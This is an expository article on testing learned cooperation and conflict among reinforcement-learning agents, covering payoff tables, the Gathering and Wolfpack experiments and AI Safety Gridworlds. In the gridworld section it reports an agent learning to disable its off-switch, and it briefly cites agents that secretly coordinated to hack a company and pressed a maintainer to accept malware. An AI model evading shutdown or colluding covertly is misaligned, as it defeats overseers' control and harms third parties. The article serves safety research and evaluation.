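# Testing learned cooperation and conflict, from apple-gathering games to complex social environments

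## Social dilemmas and agents that learn by reward

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, or fears exploitation by the others, yet all do better if all cooperate. Fishing crews that share one stock of fish face such a dilemma. Economists, biologists and psychologists have studied social dilemmas for decades, mostly through games with two players and two moves. Computer scientists added artificial agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings, act, and adjust their behaviour according to the reward they receive. Researchers put two or more agents into a game where self-interest and the common good conflict, let them learn over many thousands of steps without instructing them to cooperate or fight, and record what they do.

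Experiments of this kind on the simplest games go back to the 1990s. Around 2017, learning methods based on neural networks made it possible to use games with a map, moving players and resources that run out. In 2025 and 2026, researchers were running similar tests on agents built from large language models. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a plain-language account from DeepMind, suggested that models of learning agents could help people understand and control systems like the economy or road traffic. Whether they can depends on how well results in one environment predict behaviour in other environments and outside the tests altogether.

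### The payoff table

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Leibo and colleagues' version, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies against the other, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying shortens a suspect's own sentence by a year whatever the other does. If both suspects reason this way, they both testify, and each serves a year longer than if both had stayed silent.

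Game theorists strip the story down to two moves, cooperate and defect, and four numbers:

- R, the reward to each player when both cooperate;
- P, the punishment for each when both defect;
- S, the "sucker" payoff of a cooperator whose partner defects;
- T, the temptation payoff of a defector whose partner cooperates.

With years in prison as negative payoffs, the suspects' game has R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and T = 0. Plenty of other numbers produce a dilemma too, and Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the technical paper behind the DeepMind account, use four conditions to pick them out:

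1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: cooperating with a cooperator beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The least obvious condition, 2R > T + S, ensures that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Suppose R is 3 and S is 0, but T is 7. Players who take turns then average 3.5 per round, more than the 3 they would each get by always cooperating, so defecting would no longer always be against the pair's interest.

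*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, defines greed and fear as differences between payoffs rather than as feelings, so the terms can apply to software as well as to people. Greed is T − R, the extra amount a player earns by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating too. Fear is P − S, the amount a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too.

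Three standard games show the possible combinations. The payoffs are those that Leibo and colleagues print; the checks are simple arithmetic.

| Game | R | S | T | P | 2R against T + S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 > 4 | 1, present | 1, present |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 > 5 | 1, present | −1, absent |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 > 3 | −1, absent | 1, present |

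In all three games, R is larger than both P and S, so they are all social dilemmas. Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

The games differ in how much a player's best move depends on its partner. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates.

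- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + (1 − p), which is 3p + 1. Defection is always ahead by exactly 1, and no assurance about the partner changes that.
- In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 4p and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Cooperation is the better move as soon as p exceeds one half, so trust is enough to solve the problem.
- In Chicken the two expressions change places: cooperating earns 2p + 1 and defecting earns 4p. Defection pays only against a partner who will probably give way.

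Agents can therefore defect for different reasons. In a Stag Hunt, they may defect only because they doubt their partner will cooperate. A remedy that works there, such as a reliable signal of intent, would not help players in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

All these situations are mixed-motive, meaning the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In chess the players' interests conflict completely, while two people carrying a sofa have a common interest. *Fairness over Equality (2026)* extends the conditions to players with unequal stakes by using separate payoffs for each player. It requires that both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and that both have the temptation or both have the fear.

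### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a reward and a new observation. Nobody tells it which action would have been best. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field, illustrate this loop with an imagined run. An agent in state 65 has four possible actions. It takes action 2, receives 7 units of reward and lands in state 15. There it takes action 1, loses 4 units and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, this time receiving 5 units and landing in state 44. The same action in the same state had a different result because chance plays a part, so the agent has to repeat the action to learn what it is worth on average.

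The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. A policy can be a short table or a large neural network, and it may involve chance, such as turning left with 70% probability.

One common way to learn a policy is to keep an estimate, written Q(o, a), of the long-run reward that follows from taking action a after observation o. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

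new Q(o, a) = old Q(o, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q at the next observation) − old Q(o, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, α sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount factor, explained below. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate at the next observation is 3, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1. The term in brackets is 1 + 2.97 − 2 = 1.97, so the estimate rises to 2.197. Repeated updates carry the effect of a reward back, one step at a time, to the estimates for the actions that led to it. Leibo and colleagues used this rule, with a neural network producing the estimates. Their agents chose every action at random at first, and one in ten by the end of training. Otherwise they took the action with the highest estimate. Without some random actions, an agent would never discover what rewards its untried actions bring.

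The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value when γ is 0.99, but less than 0.01 percent when γ is 0.9. Kaelbling and colleagues mention that γ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of surviving another step, or as a mathematical device that keeps an endless sum finite.

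The choice of γ can change which behaviour an agent learns. In a small example from the same survey, an agent chooses among three paths at the start and has no further choices. At γ = 0.9 the paths are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. At γ = 0.2 the first is best, because its reward comes soonest. Selfish behaviour can depend on γ in the same way. Attacking a rival may bring no immediate reward and be useful only later, when the rival is out of the way, so an agent with a low γ can look peaceful for reasons unrelated to the common good. Anyone comparing two experiments on cooperation should therefore check γ before interpreting a difference between them.

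### Several learners in one world

With a second learner, the setting becomes a Markov game, which is played over many steps. At each step, all players act at once. The state of the world and the players' actions determine each player's reward and the next state, though chance may also affect which state comes next. The payoff table is the special case in which the world has only one state and every player sees it completely.

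Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, point to two resulting complications. How good a player's policy is now depends on the other players' policies, so there is no longer a single best policy to find. An action also affects both the immediate reward and the situations the players will face later.

Most of the games in this field also have partial observation, meaning that each player sees only part of the state. In the 2017 experiments, an agent saw a window of 16 by 21 squares of the map, mostly in front of it, so a rival could approach unseen from behind. Players with different views may also form inconsistent beliefs about the same world. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games (2026)* describes this difficulty as specific to decentralised settings with several agents.

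The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to let each learn as if it were alone. Each of these independent learners has its own estimates or its own network, receives only its own reward, and treats the others as part of the environment. It does not reason about how its actions will affect what the others learn to do. Leibo and colleagues call this a kind of bounded rationality, and adopt it because it makes learning in these games tractable.

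The standard theory, as Kaelbling and colleagues set it out, assumes a stationary environment, where the probabilities of rewards and of next states stay the same over time. A second learner breaks that assumption, because its behaviour changes as it learns. Suppose two independent learners play a Stag Hunt, where catching the stag takes both of them. Early on both act at random, so hunting the stag usually fails, and each lowers its estimate of the reward for trying. By the time one of them has become a competent hunter, the other may have given up. Each has adapted to how its partner used to behave. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation (2026)* still lists this non-stationarity among the main obstacles to cooperation, along with the problem of working out which action, by which agent, earned a given reward.

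Theory offers limited help in predicting what outcomes such learners will reach. Yorulmaz and colleagues study a fairly weak kind of stable outcome, in which no player could gain by committing in advance to some other policy. They prove that if a widely used but unproven assumption about computation holds, no fast procedure can bring independent learners close to such an outcome in every discounted Markov game with mixed interests. They also give a slower procedure that can. The hardness result is about the worst case, and a small game may well be easy, but it helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from running the agents and observing what they do.

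### What a single-move table leaves out

Leibo and colleagues argue that real cooperation differs from the single choice to cooperate or defect in a payoff table. It takes time, as when a crew spares a fish stock through hundreds of small decisions over a season. It comes in degrees, since a player may attack rarely, often or constantly, and someone has to decide where defection begins. Each player also sees part of what the other has begun to do and can respond, rather than choosing blindly at the same instant. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperative" and "defecting" to whole policies, and they call a Markov game whose policies have dilemma payoffs a sequential social dilemma. Their apple-collecting game, Gathering, is an example.

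For testing, the most important thing a table of rewards leaves out is skill. An agent has to learn how to cooperate while it learns whether cooperation is worthwhile, and cooperating may be much harder or much easier to carry out than defecting. Changing the numbers in the table cannot represent that difference in difficulty.

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, show that changes to the environment can strongly affect whether agents learn to cooperate, even when the rewards stay the same. They built a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents that reach the stag together earn 25 each, an agent that reaches it alone loses 1, and a plant is worth 2. They made eight variants by varying whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag did, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent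 or at random. Independent learners trained five times in each variant, for four million steps each time. In five variants, they learned a mixture of hunting and foraging that earned far more than foraging alone could. In the other three, they almost always ended up foraging, for a joint reward of about 4, compared with 50 for successful hunting.

Longer training and a search over learning settings did not help in those three variants. What helped was first training the agents in a version where plants were worth nothing. When the researchers restored the plants' value, the agents kept hunting at least part of the time. When two of these trained hunters met, each averaged between 8 and 15, compared with about 2 for a pair of foragers. Given those averages, a trained hunter does better by hunting whenever the chance that its partner is also a hunter is above roughly 10 to 20 percent, so the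 payoffs alone hardly explain the foraging. A more likely cause is that beginners seldom reach a wandering stag together and so rarely experience what hunting is worth. Yasir and colleagues blame rising complexity in general, but their results fit that only loosely. The stag moved randomly in all three failed variants, and in one of them nothing else was random. However, agents in a fourth variant with a randomly moving stag did not settle on foraging. The exact boundary between the variants that fail and those that succeed is uncertain, because the study used one learning algorithm and five runs per variant.

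Staged testing measures the same kind of behaviour in increasingly complex environments, to catch such reversals before anyone depends on the agent. Researchers choose a behaviour, such as attacking rivals or sparing a shared resource, and a way to measure it, separate from reward, that works at every stage. They train or place the agents in a simple environment whose payoffs they know, and record both the measure and the reward. Then they change something, such as the map, the supply of resources, the number of players or the partners, and measure again. If the behaviour holds, they move on to a harder environment. If it changes, they vary the conditions one at a time to find the cause, and until they find it, they treat the earlier result as applying only to the earlier environment.

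## The apple-gathering game and the wolf hunt

Leibo and colleagues tested their idea of a sequential social dilemma on two small games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can knock each other out of play for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal and can catch it together or alone. The researchers used ordinary self-interested learners rather than trying to build agents that cooperate. They varied the games and the agents, and recorded how often the agents fought or cooperated and how much reward they earned.

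### Gathering

Each apple gives one point to the player that collects it, then disappears and grows back after a fixed number of steps. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead. A player hit twice drops out of the game for a fixed number of steps. Hits don't change either player's score, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. On each step a player picks one of eight actions: move forward, backward, left or right, turn left, turn right, fire the beam, or stand still. Each agent was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate rewards. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Training lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, with a discount factor of 0.99.

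Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by dividing the number of times an agent fired the beam by the time both players were in the game. They then varied how long apples took to regrow, which sets how scarce they are, and how long a removed player stayed out of the game, which they call the "conflict-cost". The name is a little misleading, because a longer removal harms the player that is out and gives the player that fired more time alone with the apples.

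Agents learned to fire their beams more often when apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's beam use did change later, it nearly always rose.

An example with invented numbers shows why both settings matter. Suppose one apple grows back every two steps, and a single player is quick enough to collect them all. Two players who share equally get 0.25 apples per step each, while a player alone gets 0.5, so removing the rival for 20 steps gains the attacker 5 extra apples. If chasing and hitting the rival takes 8 steps in which the attacker collects nothing, the attacker gives up 2 apples and ends up 3 ahead. If the removal lasts only 4 steps, the gain is 1 apple and the attacker ends up 1 behind. If apples grow back faster than two players can pick them, a player alone collects no more than when sharing, so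 removing the rival gains nothing however long it lasts.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two learning agents play wolves and chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. A wolf that captures the prey with the other wolf outside the radius receives the lone reward, which is lower than the team reward each wolf receives when both are inside. Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by imagining scavengers that might steal a carcass from one wolf but not from two.

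Having a partner nearby therefore never reduces the capturing wolf's reward. Hunting alone is presumably attractive because it is faster, since a wolf that waits for its partner could be chasing prey instead.

The measure of defection here is two minus the average number of wolves inside the capture radius when the prey is caught. It is 0 if the wolves always hunt together and 1 if they always hunt alone. When Leibo and colleagues increased either the capture radius or the team reward relative to the lone reward, the number of wolves per capture rose. The wolves found two ways to cooperate. Sometimes they met first and then went after the prey together. Other times, one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for its partner.

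The result for the team reward is more convincing than the result for the radius, because a larger team reward doesn't change what counts as a joint capture. With a larger radius, a partner can be further away and still count, so measured cooperation would rise even if neither wolf changed its behaviour.

### From a running game to a payoff table

Beam use and lone captures describe what agents do. To find out whether a game is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues also needed the four payoffs R, P, S and T, and a game with thousands of possible situations does not come with such a table. Their definition of a sequential social dilemma says how to get one:

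1. Choose a measure of social behaviour, α, that gives each policy π a number. In Gathering this is the rate of beam use.
2. Choose two thresholds. Policies with α(π) below the lower threshold form the cooperative set, Πᶜ. Policies with α(π) above the upper threshold form the defecting set, Πᴰ. Policies in between belong to neither.
3. For any pair of policies and any starting state s, define each player's long-term payoff V(s) as the expected sum of its discounted rewards from s onwards.
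4. Take a cooperative policy and a defecting policy. R(s) is the payoff to each player when both follow the cooperative policy, and P(s) is the payoff when both follow the defecting one. When the two policies meet, S(s) goes to the cooperator and T(s) to the defector.
5. Check the payoff conditions for a social dilemma. If they hold for some starting state, the game together with these two sets of policies is a sequential social dilemma.

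Formally, a sequential social dilemma is a triple (M, Πᶜ, Πᴰ), where M is the Markov game and Πᶜ and Πᴰ are the sets of cooperative and defecting policies. Because the definition includes these sets, a map and its rules form a dilemma only relative to particular ways of playing.

Nobody can calculate the payoffs exactly in a game like Gathering, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them by simulation. They took cooperative policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and defecting policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. They then drew policies from the two sets, had them play an episode against each other, and entered the rewards in the matching cell of a two-by-two table, repeating this until the averages stopped changing. They made one of these empirical payoff matrices for each combination of regrowth time and removal time.

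As an invented example, suppose the row agent in one version of Gathering collects these average numbers of apples per episode:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 30 | S = 8 |
| Agent defects | T = 42 | P = 18 |

Mutual cooperation yields 30 apples (R), more than mutual defection (P, 18) or being exploited (S, 8). Exploiting a cooperator yields 42 (T), so taking turns at exploitation yields T + S = 50 over two rounds, less than the 2R = 60 from steady cooperation. Greed (T − R) is 12 apples and fear (P − S) is 10. Both are positive, so this version of the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

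In the real tables for Gathering, most of the versions that met the conditions were also Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take all the apples. The fear, which is less obvious, came from the fact that an agent facing an aggressive partner did worse by staying peaceful than by attacking back. Leibo and colleagues point out that two aggressive agents usually take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent with an aggressive partner gets none.

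For Wolfpack, the cooperative policies came from agents trained with a large radius and a large team reward, and the defecting policies from agents trained with small values of both. The payoff tables matched Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt, depending on the settings, and some settings produced no dilemma.

Gathering and some versions of Wolfpack therefore have the same kind of payoff table. A researcher who had only the tables would expect the same factors to help or hurt cooperation in both games.

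### Changing the agents

Leibo and colleagues tested that expectation by keeping the games the same and changing the agents. They varied the discount factor, the amount of past experience an agent stores and learns from (the batch size), and the number of units in its network.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More beam use | More lone captures |
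| Larger store of experience | Less beam use | Fewer lone captures |
| Larger network | More beam use | Fewer lone captures |

In Gathering, agents with a higher discount factor, which makes them more patient, cooperated less, though one might expect patience to help cooperation. This is probably because an attack pays off only after a delay. When apples were very plentiful, even these agents did not learn to attack, since they had nothing to gain. Leibo and colleagues give no separate explanation for the effect in Wolfpack.

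The default store of experience held 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes, and the larger one held a million steps. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger store gives an agent more experience of the other agent's behaviour, which helps it dodge the beam more than aim it in Gathering and helps the wolves learn to hunt together in Wolfpack. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. A larger store also contains older experience, from when the other agent behaved differently. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, warn that such obsolete experience can hold back independent learners. In Gathering, an agent may therefore attack less because it has learned to dodge, or because it is slow to adapt to changes in its rival's behaviour.

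### Why network size had opposite effects

The study's best-known result is that agents with larger networks fought more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack. In the DeepMind account, Leibo and colleagues add that these agents were more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity tested.

Their explanation is that larger networks can learn more complicated behaviour, which means attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. An agent in Gathering can collect apples quite well while ignoring the other player, but to attack, it has to notice its rival, line up with it, hit it twice while it moves, and then return to the apples. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than chasing the prey alone because a wolf has to act differently depending on where its partner is.

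In the invented example above, a skilled attacker earns 42 apples against a peaceful partner. An agent that has not yet learned to aim might earn only 25 by attacking, compared with 30 by leaving its partner alone. Peace is the better choice at that point in its training, and an agent with a small network may never learn to attack instead.

Leibo and colleagues conclude that the easy default is cooperation in situations like Gathering and defection in situations like Wolfpack. Their result also shows that more capable agents are not consistently more or less cooperative. A developer who compared a small and a large network only in Gathering would have concluded that capability brings aggression, but the same comparison in Wolfpack would have suggested that it brings cooperation.

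The evidence is limited because the experiment compared only two network sizes and the explanation came after the result. A direct test would keep the payoffs the same and change only the difficulty, for instance by making the beam so wide that aiming is easy. If the explanation is right, agents with small networks should then fight about as much as agents with large ones. Network size can also affect how much results vary between training runs. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), a study of learning agents that can punish one another, reports much wider confidence intervals for networks with 64 units than for networks with 128. A comparison between two sizes therefore needs enough runs to tell a real difference from noise.

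Later work supports the idea that difficulty matters as well as incentives. In their grid version of the Stag Hunt, Yasir and colleagues also trained a single policy to control both hunters and maximise their joint reward, which removed any conflict of interest. This policy still ended up foraging in the same three variants where the independent learners did. Foraging counts as defection in a Stag Hunt, but neither greed nor fear can explain it here, and the policy had instead failed to find the better behaviour.

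Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) studied joint hunting more closely in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*. They placed one, two or three predators in an open area with one prey, and made the predators faster than the prey, equally fast or slower. They rewarded either all the predators for a capture or only the one that made it. Predators at least as fast as the prey caught it in about 99 percent of episodes even when alone, so a partner added little. Slow predators rarely succeeded alone and did much better in groups. Two slow predators with individual rewards both ran straight after the prey. With shared rewards, one chased while the other took a different route and cut the prey off. The predators still did well when ten human participants steered the prey with a joystick.

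Tsutsui and colleagues conclude that a division of roles like this does not require sophisticated thinking, such as reasoning about what a partner believes. Their finding is compatible with the network-size result in Wolfpack, which is only that joint hunting is harder to learn than lone hunting. Their experiment differs from Wolfpack, though, because when every predator gets the reward for any capture, their interests largely coincide and most of the social dilemma is gone.

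### Is beam use aggression?

Counting how often agents fire the beam doesn't show whether the shots hit or why the agents fired. Firing has no penalty beyond the step it takes, so an agent with no apple in reach loses almost nothing by doing it. Such moments are more common when apples are scarce, so some of the extra beam use under scarcity could be idle shooting. Researchers could check this by counting hits as well as shots, or by training agents with a harmless beam and seeing whether they still fire more when apples are scarce.

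The way Leibo and colleagues measure firing might explain why it increased with longer removals, whereas idle shooting does not. They divide the number of shots by the time both players are present. If the count includes shots fired while the rival is away, longer removals raise the rate even when the agents behave the same.

The payoff tables give some independent support for calling this behaviour aggression. In the versions that turned out to be Prisoner's Dilemmas, a peaceful agent earned less against a frequent shooter than against another peaceful agent, and the frequent shooter earned more.

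Whether using the beam harms the group depends on the game. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so a group can destroy its own supply by picking too much. Removing a rival with the beam also leaves fewer agents picking apples. When the researchers took away the beam, the agents managed the apples considerably less sustainably, so it would be a mistake to treat all beam use in that game as defection.

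Even so, the design has lasted. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a test suite that includes language-model agents, has a five-player orchard game in which players have a short beam. The beam doesn't add or subtract points, and it doesn't affect the apples.

### Who counts as a cooperator?

The experimenter chooses the thresholds between cooperation and defection, and that choice can change how a game is classified. If the experimenter lowered the upper threshold in the invented example, the defecting set would also include agents that attack only occasionally. These agents do less harm and waste some of their shots, so T might drop to 29, S might rise to 20 and P to 22, with R still at 30. Greed would then be −1 and fear would be 2. With the same map and rules, the game would have changed from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt, where trust between the players would be enough for them to cooperate.

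In practice, Leibo and colleagues sorted policies by the environment that produced them, which has a drawback that the thresholds do not. An agent trained where apples are plentiful may get a low payoff where they are scarce because it is peaceful, or because it has never had to search for apples, and the table does not separate the two effects.

Unfamiliar partners can distort the payoffs as well. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) paired independently trained agents with partners from other training runs. The agents lost at least 34 percent of their average reward in a laser-tag game, where hits earn points, but only 0.3 percent in an apple game with no tagging. Gathering has both apples and a beam, so some numbers in its payoff tables may depend on which agents trained together.

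Wang and colleagues avoid the problem of different training worlds. They note that changing the environment to produce cooperators requires a thorough understanding of it, and that a tester may not be able to change it anyway. They change the reward instead. While agent i is learning, it receives

r′ᵢ = rᵢ + a × rⱼ

where rᵢ is its own reward, rⱼ is its partner's, and a is a number from 0 to 1. At a = 0 the agent is selfish, and at a = 1 it values its partner's apples as much as its own. Cooperators and defectors can then learn in the same world. Wang and colleagues also replace the two categories with a scale. They train one cooperative and one defecting policy and blend them, so that a policy of degree w follows the cooperative one with weight w and the defecting one with weight 1 − w. The degrees give only a ranking. A policy of degree 0.6 is more cooperative than one of degree 0.3, but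 not twice as cooperative.

Wang and colleagues used the scale to build an agent that estimates how cooperative its opponent is and responds with a slightly more cooperative policy. In their version of Gathering and in a second fruit-collecting game, two such agents reached mutual cooperation, and the agent avoided exploitation by selfish opponents. They were studying what a learner ought to do, so we can't infer from their success whether ordinary self-interested learners, whose behavior Leibo and colleagues had studied, would fight less.

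*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures the dilemma without relying on cooperative and defecting sets. Its measure is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep, while giving the rest to the others, without the dilemma returning. In the first invented table, suppose each player keeps a share k of its apples and gives the rest to the other. If both cooperate, each still gets 30. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 42k + 8(1 − k), or 8 + 34k, which is more than 30 when k is above 22/34, or about 65 percent. Against a defector, cooperation remains the better choice up to about 71 percent, so the limit is 65 percent. The lower the limit, the more the players have to share to remove the dilemma. Games with many steps have no table to calculate from, so the researchers estimate the limit by training agents, starting with purely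 selfish ones.

### More players and other learners

The 2017 definition covers two players and assumes they have the same payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* drops the assumption of equal payoffs. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) extends the definition to any number of players by comparing the average payoff of cooperators with that of defectors for each possible number of cooperators. This matters for shared resources, where the harm from one defector may be small and spread over everyone else.

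The definition has also been applied to language models. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) argues mathematically, without a table of simulated payoffs, that a game in which language-model agents draw on a common resource is a sequential social dilemma. If all agents cooperate, the resource lasts indefinitely. If some defect, it eventually runs out, and an exploited cooperator gets slightly less than it would have by defecting too. The argument relies on fear. It does not show greed, which would require a defector among cooperators to earn more than it would by cooperating. A game can therefore qualify as a sequential social dilemma whether its agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma or a milder problem of trust.

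All the agents in the original experiments used the same learning algorithm. Yasir and colleagues instead used proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly in small steps, and extracted payoff tables in the same way. All three of their difficult variants were Stag Hunts. There was no greed, and fear was roughly 1.5, because a hunter paired with a forager earned only about 0.5. The procedure for building payoff tables therefore works with another algorithm and another game. But none of these later studies repeats the comparison of small and large networks in Gathering and Wolfpack, so the network-size result still depends mostly on the original runs.

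Leibo and colleagues also describe their agents in two ways that are in some tension. In the technical paper, they say that such simple learners can model only the part of cooperation that comes from habit rather than conscious deliberation. The DeepMind account compares the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. The first description fits the experiments better, since a fully rational player's peacefulness would not depend on whether its network was too small to learn to aim.

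Comparing later results with the original ones takes care, because researchers have reused the names for games with different rules. The "gathering" game of Lanctot and colleagues has no tagging, so the agents cannot attack each other. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) uses "Gathering" for a game in which apples grow back faster near other apples, and the dilemma is about picking too many. In the "Wolfpack" of *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), a capture requires at least two hunters next to the prey, and a hunter that stands there alone loses half a point. Hunting alone, which was how agents defected in the 2017 game, therefore can never succeed.

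## Why testing starts with simple environments

Gathering and Wolfpack are small games with only a few players, while real fishing crews and hunters face more complicated situations. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of tests that another DeepMind group released in the same year, helps explain why researchers start with simple environments. Each test takes place in a world of at most ten by ten squares, built around one way in which a learning agent can go wrong. By default, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. The researchers also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what they actually want it to do, such as reaching the goal without damaging anything on the way.

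### What a small grid makes possible

In a small grid, researchers can change one thing and leave the rest alone. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms for a million steps in a grid with a bridge across a lake of lava. The algorithms were A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, and Rainbow, an extension of the deep Q-network. After the researchers moved the bridge by one square, A2C averaged −78.5 points per episode and Rainbow averaged −72.5. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so even the slowest successful crossing would score −50, and the agents must have failed much of the time. Some ran straight at the lava, and others kept bumping into the same wall until time ran out. Since only the bridge had moved, its position explains the failure. In a simulated town, moving a bridge would also change who meets whom and which shops do well, and any of these changes might explain a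 drop in the score.

Small worlds also allow researchers to calculate the best strategy. In the off-switch grid, the agent's path crosses a square that has a 50 percent chance of freezing it for the rest of the episode. A button disables the freezing, but reaching it takes a detour. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the grids, gives the direct route as 8 steps and the detour as 12. An agent that gets through on the direct route scores 42, and one that presses the button scores 38. A frozen agent keeps losing a point per step and ends on −100, so the direct route averages 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29. An agent that maximises reward should press the button, although its designers want it to leave its off-switch alone. A2C learned to press it, which was the best strategy for the reward it was given.

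This advantage shrinks when several self-interested agents play, because the best strategy for each depends on the others. Even in Gathering, Leibo and colleagues had to estimate the payoffs by simulation. But a known benchmark still helps. Yasir and colleagues could recognise foraging in their Stag Hunt as a failure because they knew successful hunting was worth 50.

Training runs in simple environments take little computing, so researchers can do enough of them to find rare failures. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2025) reports learners that did very well in 95 percent of cases and failed badly in the other 5 percent. If each run has a 5 percent chance of failing, a researcher who does five runs will see no failure 77 percent of the time. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. Pihlakas and Pyykkö tested nine versions of their learning algorithms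 in nine small environments, with 100 training runs for each combination, for a total of 8,100 runs of a million steps each.

Repeated training runs can reveal rare failures only if researchers keep the bad runs. Leike and colleagues trained each agent 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C's training sometimes collapses. This shows more clearly what the algorithm usually learns, but it could hide a rare and dangerous failure.

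Failures in these worlds harm nobody. In another grid, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island, and both algorithms learned the route only after the robot had stepped into the water more than 100 times. A real robot would have been ruined the first time. This protection comes from isolation rather than simplicity, so a large simulation with no connection to the outside would be as harmless as a grid. By contrast, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents that pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. The risk grows when researchers seek realism by giving agents real tools.

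Researchers can also trace a strange result to its cause. In one room of the "friend or foe" grid, a simulated opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other, so the agent should choose at random. The Rainbow agent learned to walk into a wall until one of its random exploration moves carried it left or right. This worked reasonably well until the training schedule had cut those random moves to 1 percent. The scores alone would suggest that the agent learned to handle an adversary and then forgot how. Its path on the grid shows that it had relied on the exploration moves to make its choice random.

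In another case, the researchers replaced an agent's learning rule and confirmed that the original rule had caused a failure. A flask of whisky gives 5 points but makes 90 percent of the agent's later moves random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because its learning rule, like that of the agents in Gathering, values each action as if the best action will follow, which leaves out the effect of the random moves. When Leike and colleagues switched to a rule based on the action the agent actually takes next, the new agent walked around the flask.

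### What complexity costs

The agents in these grids trained for a million steps and those in Gathering for 40 million. Larger social games can take far more. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of games for two to sixteen players, most with around eight. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt some of these games to run faster and compared training times over a billion steps, 25 times as many as in Gathering. The ratio is only a rough guide, since the games, algorithms and observations differ.

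Guo and colleagues write that training in Melting Pot requires either more than 1,000 processors or a great deal of time. Their own software, SocialJax, runs thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. A single copy of Coins, a simple two-player game, runs at about 2,000 steps per second in SocialJax, slower than the 12,000 in the original. But 4,096 copies running together reach a total of 3.4 million steps per second.

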